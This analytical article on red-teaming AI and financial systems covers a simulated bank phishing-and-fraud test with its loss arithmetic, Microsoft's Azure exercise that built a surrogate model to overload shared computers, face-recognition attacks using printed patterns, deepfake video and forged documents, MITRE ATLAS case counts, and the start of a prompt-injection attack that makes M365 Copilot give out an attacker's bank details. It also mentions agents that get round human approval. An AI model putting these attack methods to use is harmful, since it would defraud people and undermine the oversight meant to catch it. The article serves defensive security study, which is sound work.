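Sign-in removes all of the extra loss from phishing but leaves the original €10,000. The better model halves the total loss, which saves about €1,100 more here because the gang could steal a good deal even without phishing.

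The ranking of the defences depends on the starting figures. With these pass rates, phishing-resistant sign-in becomes the better choice once the chance of unnoticed access exceeds one half. It is also better if the model already stops most payments by an uninformed gang. For example, if an uninformed gang could get only 10 per cent of its payments through and an informed one still managed 60 per cent, the expected loss would be about €14,800 with no change, €7,400 with the better model and €5,000 with phishing-resistant sign-in.

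With no change, the gang spends €12,000 and can expect to take €17,850. If it knows that phishing can't work, it can save the €4,000 phishing would cost, spend €8,000 on the rest and still expect to take €10,000. With the better model, it can expect to lose about €3,000 whether or not it tries phishing. A gang that knew these numbers would go elsewhere, although real criminals rarely know their odds so exactly.

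The difference of €1,100 is too small to settle what the bank should buy, given what the calculation leaves out. A model that halves the pass rates may also hold more legitimate payments, and the calculation doesn't include that cost. It also doesn't count the ransomware or theft of customer records that sign-in would prevent. And the zero in the table is correct only if the gang has no other way in, such as persuading the helpdesk to register a new device.

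### Where the attempts depend on one another

The formula for 30 employees assumes that they respond independently, but in practice they receive similar messages. Suppose the gang has an even chance of writing a poor message that fools 1 per cent of recipients or a good one that fools 9 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one login falls from 0.79 to 0.60, because a poor message fails with nearly everyone. The expected loss falls to about €16,000.

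If each employee has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the message, the chance that at least one of the 30 reports it is about 96 per cent. Assuming that half of successful campaigns go unnoticed therefore means assuming that the security team often gets a report but fails to find the stolen login in time.

The team's response to finding one stolen login also matters. The calculation so far gives the whole campaign a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed, however many employees the gang has deceived. Suppose instead that the bank has a separate 50 per cent chance of noticing each stolen login. A good team would use the first discovery to find the others, rather than resetting a single password and closing the case as a poor team would.

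| How the bank notices stolen logins | Chance of unnoticed access | Loss with no change | Loss with better sign-in | Loss with better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery exposes them all | 0.25 | €15,100 | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| It notices half of successful campaigns | 0.39 | €17,850 | €10,000 | €8,900 |
| Each discovery exposes only one | 0.53 | €20,600 | €10,000 | €10,300 |

In the last row, phishing-resistant sign-in becomes slightly better than the improved model. The bank's choice between two expensive projects could therefore depend on whether its security team looks for other victims after finding the first.

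Independence is least plausible for the payments. If the bank blocks one and recognises the others as part of the same attack, it can stop them all. Suppose the gang sends its payments one at a time and the bank ends the attack at the first block. If *p* is the chance that a payment passes, the expected number that get through is:

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*<sup>10</sup>

This is 0.25 payments without inside knowledge and about 1.5 with it. The overall expected loss drops from €17,850 to about €3,700, a much larger reduction than either of the bank's two projects would achieve. The gang could respond by sending all ten payments at once, but a burst of similar payments to new recipients might be easier to recognise.

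Dependence can also help the gang, because if they find a blind spot in the model, all ten payments may pass. In the Italian poisoning experiment, early payments helped later ones get through. This test can't reproduce that effect because each test account sends only one payment.

The phishing and the payments may also be linked. A bank that discovers the phishing could temporarily lower its transaction limits or require extra checks on large transfers, as Bergeron and colleagues suggest for fraud teams. The gang's payments would then be less likely to pass than if it had never tried phishing.

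### Scoring one run

Suppose the testers send their messages at 9.10 on a Tuesday in week 3. An employee reports one at 9.18. At 9.41, somebody in the payments office signs in on the fake page, and the testers take over the session. The security team deletes the remaining messages and blocks the site at 10.05, but it doesn't check whether anyone has already signed in. By lunchtime, the testers have copied the marked page from the guide to handling alerts.

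In week 8, the testers send the ten payments over five days. The model holds the second one, three hours after the first. An analyst rings the customer, learns that the payment is fraudulent and freezes the account. By Friday the bank has held four payments and released six. Its analysts treat the four as separate cases of stolen passwords. The testers move €20,000 of the released money beyond recall, and the bank recovers the other €10,000 after its analysts find two more of the frauds.

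| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flags reached | All four, without a leg-up |
| Time to detect the phishing | 8 minutes |
| Time to detect the stolen session | Never detected |
| Time to detect the first fraudulent payment sent | Never detected |
| Time from first payment to first fraud alert | 3 hours |
| Money released | €30,000 |
| Money lost after recovery | €20,000 |
| Fraud and security teams connected their signals | No |

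The number of flags shows how far the attack got, but not how hard it was to stop. A test that ended with one payment released and recovered would also have reached the third flag. The times and the money distinguish these outcomes.

A single figure for time to detection can be misleading. "Eight minutes" would look excellent and would be accurate for the phishing message, but nobody ever noticed the stolen session. The bank should start the clock at the first action each team could have observed, and report separate times for the message, the session and the payments. It should also record how long the defenders took to stop the activity after noticing it. In a foreword to the work by Bergeron and colleagues, JPMorganChase's Dan Stiving warns that criminals who find a weakness can turn an isolated problem into a serious attack within hours.

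The €30,000 matches the average in the earlier calculation by chance, and if the same test were repeated, the bank could easily release four payments or eight. The loss after recovery also depends partly on the second bank. If that bank responded slowly, the tested bank's model would look worse than it is.

The fraud and security teams each saw part of the attack, but none of the facts they had was decisive on its own. According to Trifiletti, security teams usually look for technical signs of a break-in, while fraud teams look at transaction patterns and financial losses. The security team had a closed phishing case and a record of an employee opening the fraud procedures from an unfamiliar device. The fraud team saw that four customers had each paid a new recipient €5,000 in the same week.

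If the security team had found the session in week 3 and warned the fraud team, the bank would have had five weeks to change the procedures the gang had read. That could have pushed the gang's pass rate back towards 20 per cent, which would have saved €20,000 on average. Even in week 8, analysts might have found the other six payments by connecting the four that were held.

The testers should count the signals as connected only if one team used the other's evidence in its decisions before the control team revealed the test. Two alerts in a shared database do not count if nobody compared them. A common vocabulary, MITRE's main stated reason for creating F3, can help, but the teams still have to send each other their cases.

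### What ten payments can't show

Suppose the bank improves its model, the testers send another ten payments, and the model blocks all of them. The true pass rate could still be quite high. If *p* is that rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

A model that lets through about 26 per cent of such payments would block all ten in one test in 20. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result therefore rules out only pass rates above that. The unimproved model, which lets through 20 per cent of an uninformed gang's payments, would block all ten about 11 per cent of the time.

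The testers would need 59 independent payments with no success to bring the upper limit down to 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. Sending that many through the live system would cost a lot and probably reveal the test, but the testers can run them on a copy of the model. The payments also have to differ from one another, because submitting 58 near-copies of a blocked payment adds hardly any information.

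The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose the testers send ten payments without inside knowledge and then ten with it, and two pass in the first group and six in the second, as assumed earlier. If inside knowledge made no difference and eight of the 20 payments passed anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. The test would therefore not prove the link between the phishing and the payments, on which much of the calculation depends.

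CSET (2025) proposes comparing language models with and without safeguards by trying the same attacks on both versions. The bank could run a similar comparison offline. One group of testers would plan several hundred payments using only public information, and another would plan the same number after reading the stolen procedures. A copy of the fraud model could score both sets in an afternoon. This would give a much better estimate of the two pass rates, while the live test would show whether employees and analysts notice the attack.

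Even hundreds of payments would test only one attack path. The simulated gang deceives an employee with a fake login page and sends €5,000 transfers from stolen customer accounts. It never tries a supplier, the helpdesk or a corrupt insider. Nor does it take control of cash machines or change account balances in the bank's database, as the Carbanak gang did. A bank that stops the simulated gang has little evidence about how it would handle any of those attacks. CSET points out that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee there are none.

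A good result also goes out of date. If the bank retrains its model every week, the version that blocked the test payments may have been replaced before the testers finish their report. The bank can keep the test payments and run them through each new version on a copy of the system, adding new ones so that it doesn't tune the model to a single set of examples.

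## Microsoft's exercise against its own Azure service

In 2020 Microsoft carried out a real exercise that, like the fictional bank simulation, began with a working login and ended with an attack on a model. The target was an internal service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. When someone asked the service to run a piece of software, a machine-learning model chose the physical computer to run it on. Microsoft's testers looked for requests that would make the model put too much work on one computer.

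Hyrum Anderson, then a principal architect in the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the exercise in a conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021). The fullest written account is Dark Reading's news report on the talk, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*. MITRE's ATLAS also lists an exercise against an internal Azure service as case AML.CS0010. The Dark Reading and ATLAS accounts differ on whether the testers ever had a copy of the model.

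### How a cloud computer gets overloaded

Cloud companies often promise customers more computing power than a machine can deliver at once. This is called oversubscription, and it usually works because customers seldom use everything they rent and are busy at different times. The companies can't see much of what their customers are running, so they have to rely on predictions. *Coach* (2025) describes a system that predicts these patterns of use, and reports that the system lets a cloud hold up to about 26 per cent more virtual machines, which are shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers.

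Microsoft has not published how the Azure model made its choices, but an invented example shows how such an attack could work. Suppose a physical computer has 64 processor cores and runs ten ordinary virtual machines, each of which rents eight cores but uses four, for a total load of 40. The attacker finds a way to request eight-core virtual machines that the model predicts will use only one core each. The model accepts ten of these because it predicts a total load of 50. The attacker then runs all ten at full power, which raises the load to 120 cores. If the computer divides its cores in proportion to demand, everyone's work slows to about half speed, even though the attacker has not broken into anyone else's virtual machine.

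### From a login to an overloaded computer

The testers started with credentials for the web portal where users requested resources. They assumed a real attacker could phish an employee or find a password the employee had used elsewhere. Microsoft calls this approach "Assume Breach" and was already using it when it published *Red Teaming* (2014).

According to Dark Reading, the testers found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of its data collection process. "Anyone" presumably means anyone with a login. They used this material to build a surrogate model, and tried requests on it until they found some that should overload a physical computer.

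They then signed in through a different account to request those resources. The last step was to fill the new virtual machines with programs that used as much processor time and memory as possible, which would leave too little for other users' software on the same computer.

The table sets this account beside the steps in ATLAS. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

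| ATLAS tactic | The talk, as Dark Reading reports it | Case AML.CS0010, as MITRE records it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Not described | Gather information about the model (AML.T0000) |
| Initial Access | Start with a login that an attacker could have phished | Use a valid account (AML.T0012) |
| Collection | Find readable training data and details of its collection | Find the model file and training data (AML.T0035) |
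| Exfiltration | Not described | Copy both out of the network (AML.T0025) |
| AI Attack Staging | Build a surrogate and search for harmful requests offline | Use the model itself to craft inputs offline (AML.T0043.000) |
| AI Model Access | Request resources from a second account | Reach the model through an exposed API (AML.T0040) |
| AI Attack Staging | Not described | Check that the inputs work on the live system (AML.T0042) |
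| Impact | Overload a computer that other users share | Replay the inputs to evade the model (AML.T0015) |

### Did the testers have the model?

The two accounts very probably describe the same exercise. In both, Microsoft's testers set out to disrupt an internal Azure service, using a valid account, training data and an offline search. The 2020 *Case Studies Page* of the catalogue that became ATLAS lists Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, Anderson's group, as the source of the report. The match is not certain, because that page links to no further publication and MITRE's current entry has no references.

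MITRE records that the testers found the model file and used it to craft their inputs, which would make them white-box attackers. But Anderson told the conference that the team had built a "poor man's" replica that was probably not identical to the real model. That would make them grey-box attackers, with knowledge of the training data but not of the finished model.

Anderson's version is more convincing on this point, because a team that already had the model would have little reason to build a poor imitation. The catalogue entry may use "model file" loosely for the parts of the system that the testers found, or the team may have obtained the model at another stage and Anderson left this out.

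The difference affects what Microsoft should have protected. Securing the model file would have stopped the attack if the attack required that file, but not if the training data were enough.

### A copy made without querying the original

Attackers usually have to query a model to copy it. In a 2019 case that MITRE describes, researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, trained a surrogate model on the scores, and used it to write emails that the real filter let through. Proofpoint could in principle have noticed the test emails. Kaspersky's researchers similarly trained a surrogate of one of their company's malware detectors, using its verdicts on a collection of files.

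Will Pearce, one of the Proofpoint researchers, later led the red team at Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi call copying a model the most fundamental kind of attack and recommend using it "all the time". According to Anderson, the Azure testers could copy the model without querying it because they had its training data.

This was especially useful because the system shows its users so little. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls machine-learning systems "invisible" if their ordinary users may not know when the system made a decision, or why. A person who requests a virtual machine can see that it has started, but probably not which physical computer it runs on or who else is using that computer. Learning by trial and error on the live service would therefore have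 been slow, and every attempt would have left a record.

Anderson said the team worked offline partly to avoid detection, because it didn't know what logging or monitoring Microsoft had attached to the live model. Trials on the team's own computers left no entries in the model's logs.

Microsoft still had two chances to notice the attack. Its storage system might have recorded someone reading the training data, and the portal might have recorded the unusual requests at the end. But reading the data could easily look like normal work, and the attack was nearly over by the time of the requests. The testers also switched accounts, which would have made the two events harder to connect, because the account that requested the resources need never have opened the training data. Dark Reading does not report whether they switched for this reason. If they also checked their inputs on the live system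 first, as MITRE records, Microsoft had a third chance to notice.

The exercise also suggests how the fraud gang could get the bank records that attackers were given in the Italian payment experiments. One employee's login might be enough if the bank keeps its training data in a folder that all staff can read. The bank can check who has access to that folder without hiring a red team.

### The permission and the sanity check

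The simplest way to break the chain would have been to let only the training system and a few engineers read the data. The testers could then have used the stolen login to request resources, but they would have had no data from which to build a surrogate. They could have looked for a more privileged account or experimented on the live service, but both would have taken more work and been easier to notice. In the abstract of the talk, Anderson calls access control and permissions the most significant protection for machine-learning systems.

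The permissions let the testers read the training data but not alter it, so they could not use that access to poison the model. Some organisations leave more exposed. MITRE cites a 2023 study in which the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private stores of packaged software on the open internet. About 70 per cent allowed outsiders to change their contents. The stores held more than 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without signing in.

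Microsoft's data may have been exposed because nobody thought of the model as a target. Anderson writes that models outside security products get very little protection. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses by October 2020, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The survey was small, but it suggests Azure's problem was not unusual.

Anderson also recommended a sanity check to make sure the model was not assigning too much work to a computer. In the earlier example, the company could limit the cores promised on each computer to 96, one and a half times its 64 cores, whatever the model predicts. That allows 12 virtual machines of eight cores each. With ten ordinary virtual machines already in place, the attacker could add only two. The total load would be 56 of the 64 cores, so nobody's work would slow down.

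The rule would not stop every attack. An attacker who got eight of the 12 places could still raise the load to 80 cores. But the load could never exceed 96, however badly the model misjudged the requests.

With this rule, the company needs a third more computers to do the same work, because without it the computer could run 16 ordinary virtual machines that use four cores each. *Coach* describes a less drastic compromise, which guarantees each customer part of what they rent, oversubscribes the rest, and monitors that shared part for signs that customers are competing for it. Similarly, a bank's fixed limit on payments to new recipients works even when the fraud-detection model is wrong, but it also inconveniences honest customers.

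### What Microsoft left out

The public accounts don't include a success rate, the number of requests the testers tried, the number that would have overloaded a computer, or a measure of how closely the surrogate's choices matched the real model's. According to Dark Reading, Anderson said the chosen requests would "guarantee" oversubscription. This is a strong claim for a result found on an imperfect copy of the model, and readers can't check it without the number of live attempts.

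It is also unclear from the accounts how much damage the testers did, including whether they slowed anyone's work and for how long. MITRE records that they achieved their goals on the live system, but Anderson described the overload as something they "could" cause. Because the service was internal, the people affected may have been Microsoft's own staff rather than paying customers.

MITRE's description also gives no detection times and doesn't say what the defenders saw, so it is unclear whether working offline kept the testers hidden to the end or whether the second account's requests set off an alarm. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description and adds categories such as "Information Leak", but no measurements. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one company's ordinary permissions could expose a model to attack, but weak evidence about how often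 such an attack would succeed.

### Microsoft's AI red team since then

Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018. In an April 2025 article for SC Media, the team's founder recalled that its mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. Doing so did not always involve a long series of intrusion steps. In another 2020 exercise that MITRE lists, AML.CS0011, Microsoft's testers used an automated system to keep altering an image until a model in a new product misclassified it. The only conventional step was gathering information about the model.

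The team's work has since become much broader. By January 2025 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products and was using the same method to describe threats from both security attacks and other harms. Tori Westerhoff, a researcher on the team, says in Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* that the team may be given anything from a single product feature to a leading AI model to test. It also examines situations where an AI system might escape human control.

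Much of Microsoft's recent published work concerns AI agents, which use language models to take actions as well as write text. After 12 months of red-team exercises against agents already in use, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of the ways agents can fail. The list already covered attackers who take over an agent, plant false information in its memory, or get around a person who is supposed to approve its actions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) covers failures that appear when many agents interact.

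Microsoft has also automated some of the testing. It offers customers a tool, based on the red team's open-source software PyRIT, that probes models and agents for weaknesses at scale (Microsoft, 2025). This is closer to adversarial testing than to adversarial simulation, because sending thousands of hostile prompts to a model would not reveal that every employee can read its training data.

It is unclear from these publications whether the team still runs full attack chains like the one against Azure. Tests of agents in use must involve more than a model, since testing whether an attacker can get around human approval requires a person or an approval system. But a list of failure types does not show whether any single exercise began with a stolen login and ended with damage to a live service. Attacks on agents may also need fewer steps, because an agent may already have permission to read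 files and request resources. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets access that the Azure testers had to combine two accounts to get.

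## Face recognition attacked by testers and by criminals

None of the crimes in MITRE's catalogue resembles the Azure exercise, so it is hard to judge how well those testers imitated a real attacker. Face recognition allows a better comparison because both testers and criminals have defeated it.

A face recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. In verification, the system compares a new picture with one of the person the user claims to be, and accepts the user if the lists are close enough. In identification, it compares the new picture with pictures of many known people and names the closest match. Systems that people use from home often add a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that the camera is pointed at a living person rather than a photograph or recording.

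### MITRE's printed pattern

In 2020 MITRE's AI red team tried to make a commercial face identification service give a wrong answer the team had chosen. MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists the exercise as case AML.CS0012. The testers gathered information about the model and used a valid account to reach the service's API. They sent it queries and learned which people the service could name.

They then collected similar public data and trained a surrogate model. Because they owned the surrogate, they could compute its gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. An attacker can use the gradients to adjust the pixels repeatedly, turning a meaningless patch into a pattern that pushes the model towards a particular name.

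A pattern that works as a computer file may fail on paper, because a camera sees it from varying distances and angles and in varying light. The team used a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the pattern that works best on average across such changes:

δ* = arg max<sub>δ</sub> E<sub>t</sub>[log *p*(*y* | *t*(*x*, δ))]

Here *x* is the original picture, δ is the pattern added to it, *t* is a random change of angle, size or lighting, and *p* is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong name *y*. E is the average over many random changes, and "arg max" picks the pattern that makes this average highest. The team printed the pattern and placed it in the camera's view, and the real service made the mistake the team wanted.

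MITRE's record includes no success rate, cost or number of queries, and no information on whether the service's operator noticed anything. The exercise does show that the full attack, from start to finish, can work against a commercial product and a real camera. However, the testers aimed only to make the service give a wrong answer, and did not go on to enter a building or take money, as a criminal would want to.

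### Shanghai's false invoices

From 2018, two people surnamed Wu and Zhou used stolen identities to get into a Chinese government tax platform, where their shell company could issue false invoices. The platform checked each user's face through a phone camera. The pair bought high-definition photographs on an online black market and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. According to a suspect's confession quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the camera on a specially prepared phone never started, and the system received a ready-made video instead.

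The pair could also buy everything else they needed. MITRE ATLAS lists cheap customised phones, modified phone software, and a virtual camera, which is a program that presents a video file as if it were live. Splaitor's *China's Facial Recognition System* cites a Chinese newspaper investigation that found black-market identities for 30 to 250 yuan each, or about $5 to $38. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a separate case in which a group paid 50 to 100 yuan per photograph and made similar videos to pass identity checks in apps. These market prices suggest that the faces were a minor expense in the Shanghai scheme, though they are not records of what the pair paid. The pair had to know which movements the check required, which any user could find out by trying it, but they apparently needed to know nothing about the model.

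According to MITRE's record, the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, but MITRE seems to have confused the amount written on the invoices with what the pair earned. The South China Morning Post values the false invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) and reports that the scheme made millions of yuan. A company that buys a false invoice to reduce its taxes would be very unlikely to pay the full amount. In *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, Zhu describes what is almost certainly the same case, in which two people went to jail and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan ($10,836). None of these accounts explains how the authorities discovered the scheme.

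### A man with several wigs

Between October 2020 and December 2021, a New Jersey man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California, which relied on a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants. He took real people's names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. He then acquired forged driving licences with those details and photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the matching wig when ID.me asked for a selfie.

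The face recognition model gave the correct answer, since the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The failure was in ID.me's document check, which combines AI with other methods. A more accurate face model would not have helped, but comparing the licence photograph with the state's photograph of the real person probably would have. ID.me might also have caught the man sooner by searching for the same face across accounts, and he may have worn the wigs to defeat such a search.

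California approved dozens of the claims and sent debit cards loaded with the benefits to addresses the man controlled, and he withdrew the money from cash machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, he sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. He could tolerate many rejections because each new claim required little more than another stolen identity and another forged licence. ID.me's own investigators eventually identified him and told the federal authorities. His sentence also covered a separate loan fraud.

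### Fake video at the bank

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify the identity of new customers, and many do it through a phone app. In 2024 the red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification, tested one such mobile service by feeding it face-swapped video, which puts one person's face on another person's movements. The testers got past the face recognition and two types of liveness check, a passive one that examines the picture for signs of fakery and an active one that asks the user to do something. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work, and MITRE ATLAS cites no outside account of the exercise.

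Criminals could already buy a similar tool. In October 2024 the security company Cato Networks reported on ProKYC, a tool on sale to fraudsters who want accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial firms. It produces a false identity document and a matching deepfake selfie video. MITRE classes this as a real incident, but its record describes how a buyer could use the tool and includes no named victim or reported loss. The exercise is evidence that the method can work, and the sale of ProKYC is evidence that somebody expects criminals to pay for it, but neither shows that a bank lost money.

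An earlier case does involve a loss, although its details are limited. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman who took a call in June 2021 from a man posing as a police officer. He persuaded her to move her savings into a new account at the Bank of Communications, and 430,000 yuan ($60,680) disappeared within minutes, even though the transfer should have required a face check. It is unclear how the thieves passed that check, but they first needed the phone call to get her savings into an account they could access.

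The gang in the bank example needs outside accounts to receive the stolen payments, and it could use fake video to open them at another bank under false names. The attack would then depend partly on that bank's face check, which a test of the first bank alone would not cover.

| | MITRE's exercise | Shanghai | ID.me | ProKYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chosen wrong answer | Income from false invoices | Unemployment benefits | Accounts in false names |
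| Skill | Training a model and attacking it | Combining bought phones and software | Disguise and use of forged documents | Running a bought tool |
| Cost | Unpublished, probably mostly experts' time | Phones, software, and identities at perhaps 30–250 yuan each | Identities, forged licences and wigs, prices unknown | The tool's price, not in MITRE's record |
| Knowledge of the model | The names it could return, and a surrogate | The movements it asked for | The steps ID.me publishes for all users | What the check asks for |
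| Steps outside the model | Getting an account, printing the pattern | Stolen identities, a shell company, finding buyers | Stolen identities, postal addresses, cash withdrawals | Forged documents, using the account |
| How it came to light | MITRE published it | Unknown | ID.me's investigators | Researchers found the tool on sale |

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

None of the criminals in the table used the kind of optimisation that MITRE's testers did. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that this is normal because cybercrime is a business, and a criminal will not use a sophisticated method while a simple one still works. Researchers have different incentives. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89 per cent considered only neural networks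 and 63 per cent used images. Only 20 per cent experimented on real systems, and 27 per cent did not mention costs.

They argue that fooling a model is often not enough for an attack to succeed. Facebook's spam defences have four layers, which look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual patterns of activity, and forbidden content. The neural networks that researchers like to attack are used mostly in the last layer. A spammer who makes an image that fools the content model may still fail because the account looks fake, and usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

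They also looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The tricks were crude. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping, and others left out the name or logo. Some pages used more than one trick. According to MITRE ATLAS, pages with altered logos got past the component that compares them with real brands, but other components caught them.

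This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. The researchers examined only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have received a confidently safe score and been left out of the sample, and an attacker using gradients would aim for such a score. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can reliably tell from a finished page how its maker designed it, and they conclude only that the use of gradients was unlikely.

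The effort an attack takes is also harder to measure than researchers often assume. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors without looking any different. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant used 608, so by that count the winners' attack took less effort. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners made their last submission on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. A criminal who could query the detectors freely would probably prefer the method that took 12 days.

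The face cases fit the argument fairly well. In Shanghai, the fraudsters attacked the path between the camera and the model. In California, the face model never made a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues point to research in which an attack also succeeds even though the model's output is correct. These cases don't prove that the criminals chose the cheapest route, because nobody knows which others they considered.

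Apruzzese and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their study because they examine attacks on AI, and deepfakes use AI as the attacker's tool. When a fraudster uses a deepfake video to fool face recognition at an identity check, AI is both the tool and the target. The fraudster computes no gradients, but the developers of the face-swapping model almost certainly did when they trained it.

MITRE's printed pattern can still be a realistic attack where the attacker can't replace the camera's picture. Somebody who has to pass a camera in an office lobby must change what it sees, though a gang might find it easier to follow an employee through the door. A fraudster at home controls the phone and can replace the picture, so printing a pattern would be pointless. A red team that wants to imitate account fraud should therefore begin with fake video and forged documents. It can add gradient methods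 to find out how badly the model might fail, but should report that result separately from its estimate of what a gang would do.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) defends gradient tests differently, arguing that an attacker without gradients can do much the same search less efficiently by making random changes, keeping whichever works best and repeating. A gradient test therefore also gives some evidence of what a patient attacker could do without gradients. This argument is persuasive if the attacker can test files privately against a copy of the detector. It is less persuasive for a bank's identity check, where every failed attempt may alert someone.

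### Counting the known cases

MITRE ATLAS contains 68 case studies, of which 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. Sorted by their main method, the incidents look like this:

| Main method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Getting a model or AI tool to misjudge an input | 5 |
| Using stolen logins or badly protected systems | 4 |
| Hiding malicious code or instructions in software or model files | 4 |
| Feeding a system bad training data | 2 |
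| Using a language model as part of malware | 2 |
| Copying a model through mass queries | 1 |

Thirteen of the 18 incidents did not depend mainly on deceiving a model with a crafted input, which supports the view that attackers usually use other methods. The other five are the Shanghai and ID.me cases, the phishing pages, ProKYC, and malware containing text meant to mislead AI analysis tools. That text failed against every model the researchers tried. Only the Shanghai and ID.me cases combine a deceived check with a documented fraud, and both involve face recognition.

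The term "incident" is also used loosely. In one of the 18, security researchers got into the systems of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. In another, an intruder inserted destructive instructions into an Amazon coding tool, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

The ratio of 50 to 18 is a poor measure of how often criminals attack AI. Security companies publicise their exercises because this brings in customers, while criminals keep their attacks quiet and many victims would prefer to do the same. An incident enters the catalogue only if someone notices it, understands it and reports it. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported the Shanghai case, and Norton's researchers reported the phishing pages. MITRE (2026) has since made it easier for outsiders to submit cases and now updates the catalogue monthly, so the ratio could change even if criminals attack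 AI as often as before.

Counting techniques by maturity label, which reflects whether anyone has documented their use, would not settle the matter either. Searching preprint sites for research about a target's AI is labeled "Demonstrated", but searching journals and conference papers is only "Feasible", probably because testers at the security company Palo Alto Networks recorded finding a useful paper on a preprint site. Even "Realized", the label for use in a real incident, needs checking. MITRE applies it to acquiring public AI material, and one of the incidents linked to this technique is the Clearview case, where the record describes what adversaries "could have downloaded". Other incidents may support the label better.

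### Attacks that nobody catches

Perhaps sophisticated attackers are missing from the record because they are good at staying out of it. Suppose one attack in ten uses gradients, and investigators correctly identify such attacks a tenth as often as simple ones. Gradient attacks would then make up only about 1 per cent of known cases:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.011

A catalogue of 18 incidents would then probably contain no gradient attacks. Even if the five cases of deception were an unbiased random sample, finding no gradient attack among them would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such attacks make up less than about 45 per cent of all deception cases.

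This objection has limits. A bank or a tax office usually notices missing money eventually, so a wave of successful thefts would leave losses even if nobody could explain them. The objection also isn't evidence that hidden gradient attacks exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it relies on 2022 work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude by allowing that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

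Changing prices are a stronger reason for caution. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, says the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation. That explains why a single gang wouldn't bother to build one, and also why somebody might build one to sell. If the tool costs €200,000 to develop and 500 gangs buy it, a price of €400 each covers the cost.

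Fake video seems to have become somewhat easier to obtain. The Shanghai pair had to assemble phones, modified software and an animation app from separate sources, while ProKYC's customers can get the document and the video from one seller. A red team that copies only the methods in old case files may therefore leave out an attack that has since become cheap. Before each test, it should find out what criminals can buy, what it costs, and whether the attacker in its profile could afford it.

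## Redirecting a payment through a company's AI assistant

An employee who has to pay a supplier may ask the company's AI assistant to find the supplier's bank details in old emails and files. In August 2024, testers from the security company Zenity showed that an outside attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot answer with their own account number instead. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the attack at Black Hat USA, a security conference. ATLAS lists it as case AML.CS0026, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider".

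Copilot comes with Microsoft's office programs and can search its user's emails, Teams messages, calendar and shared files. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out passages that seem relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Copilot also cites the files it used so that people can check the answer. The attack uses both the search and the citations against the employee.

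### From an email to a false answer

MITRE divides the attack into 14 steps, six of which took place before the testers sent anything to the victim. They first noticed that Copilot indexes every email that reaches an inbox, even if the recipient never opens it. They then questioned Copilot and learned from its replies which markers it uses to separate documents from other text and what its internal search function is called.

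The testers then wrote the two parts of their email. One contained false bank details, worded so that a search for the supplier's details would find them. The other was a prompt injection, text that the model would follow as an instruction. They refined the injection by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot, so the victim would not see the failed attempts.

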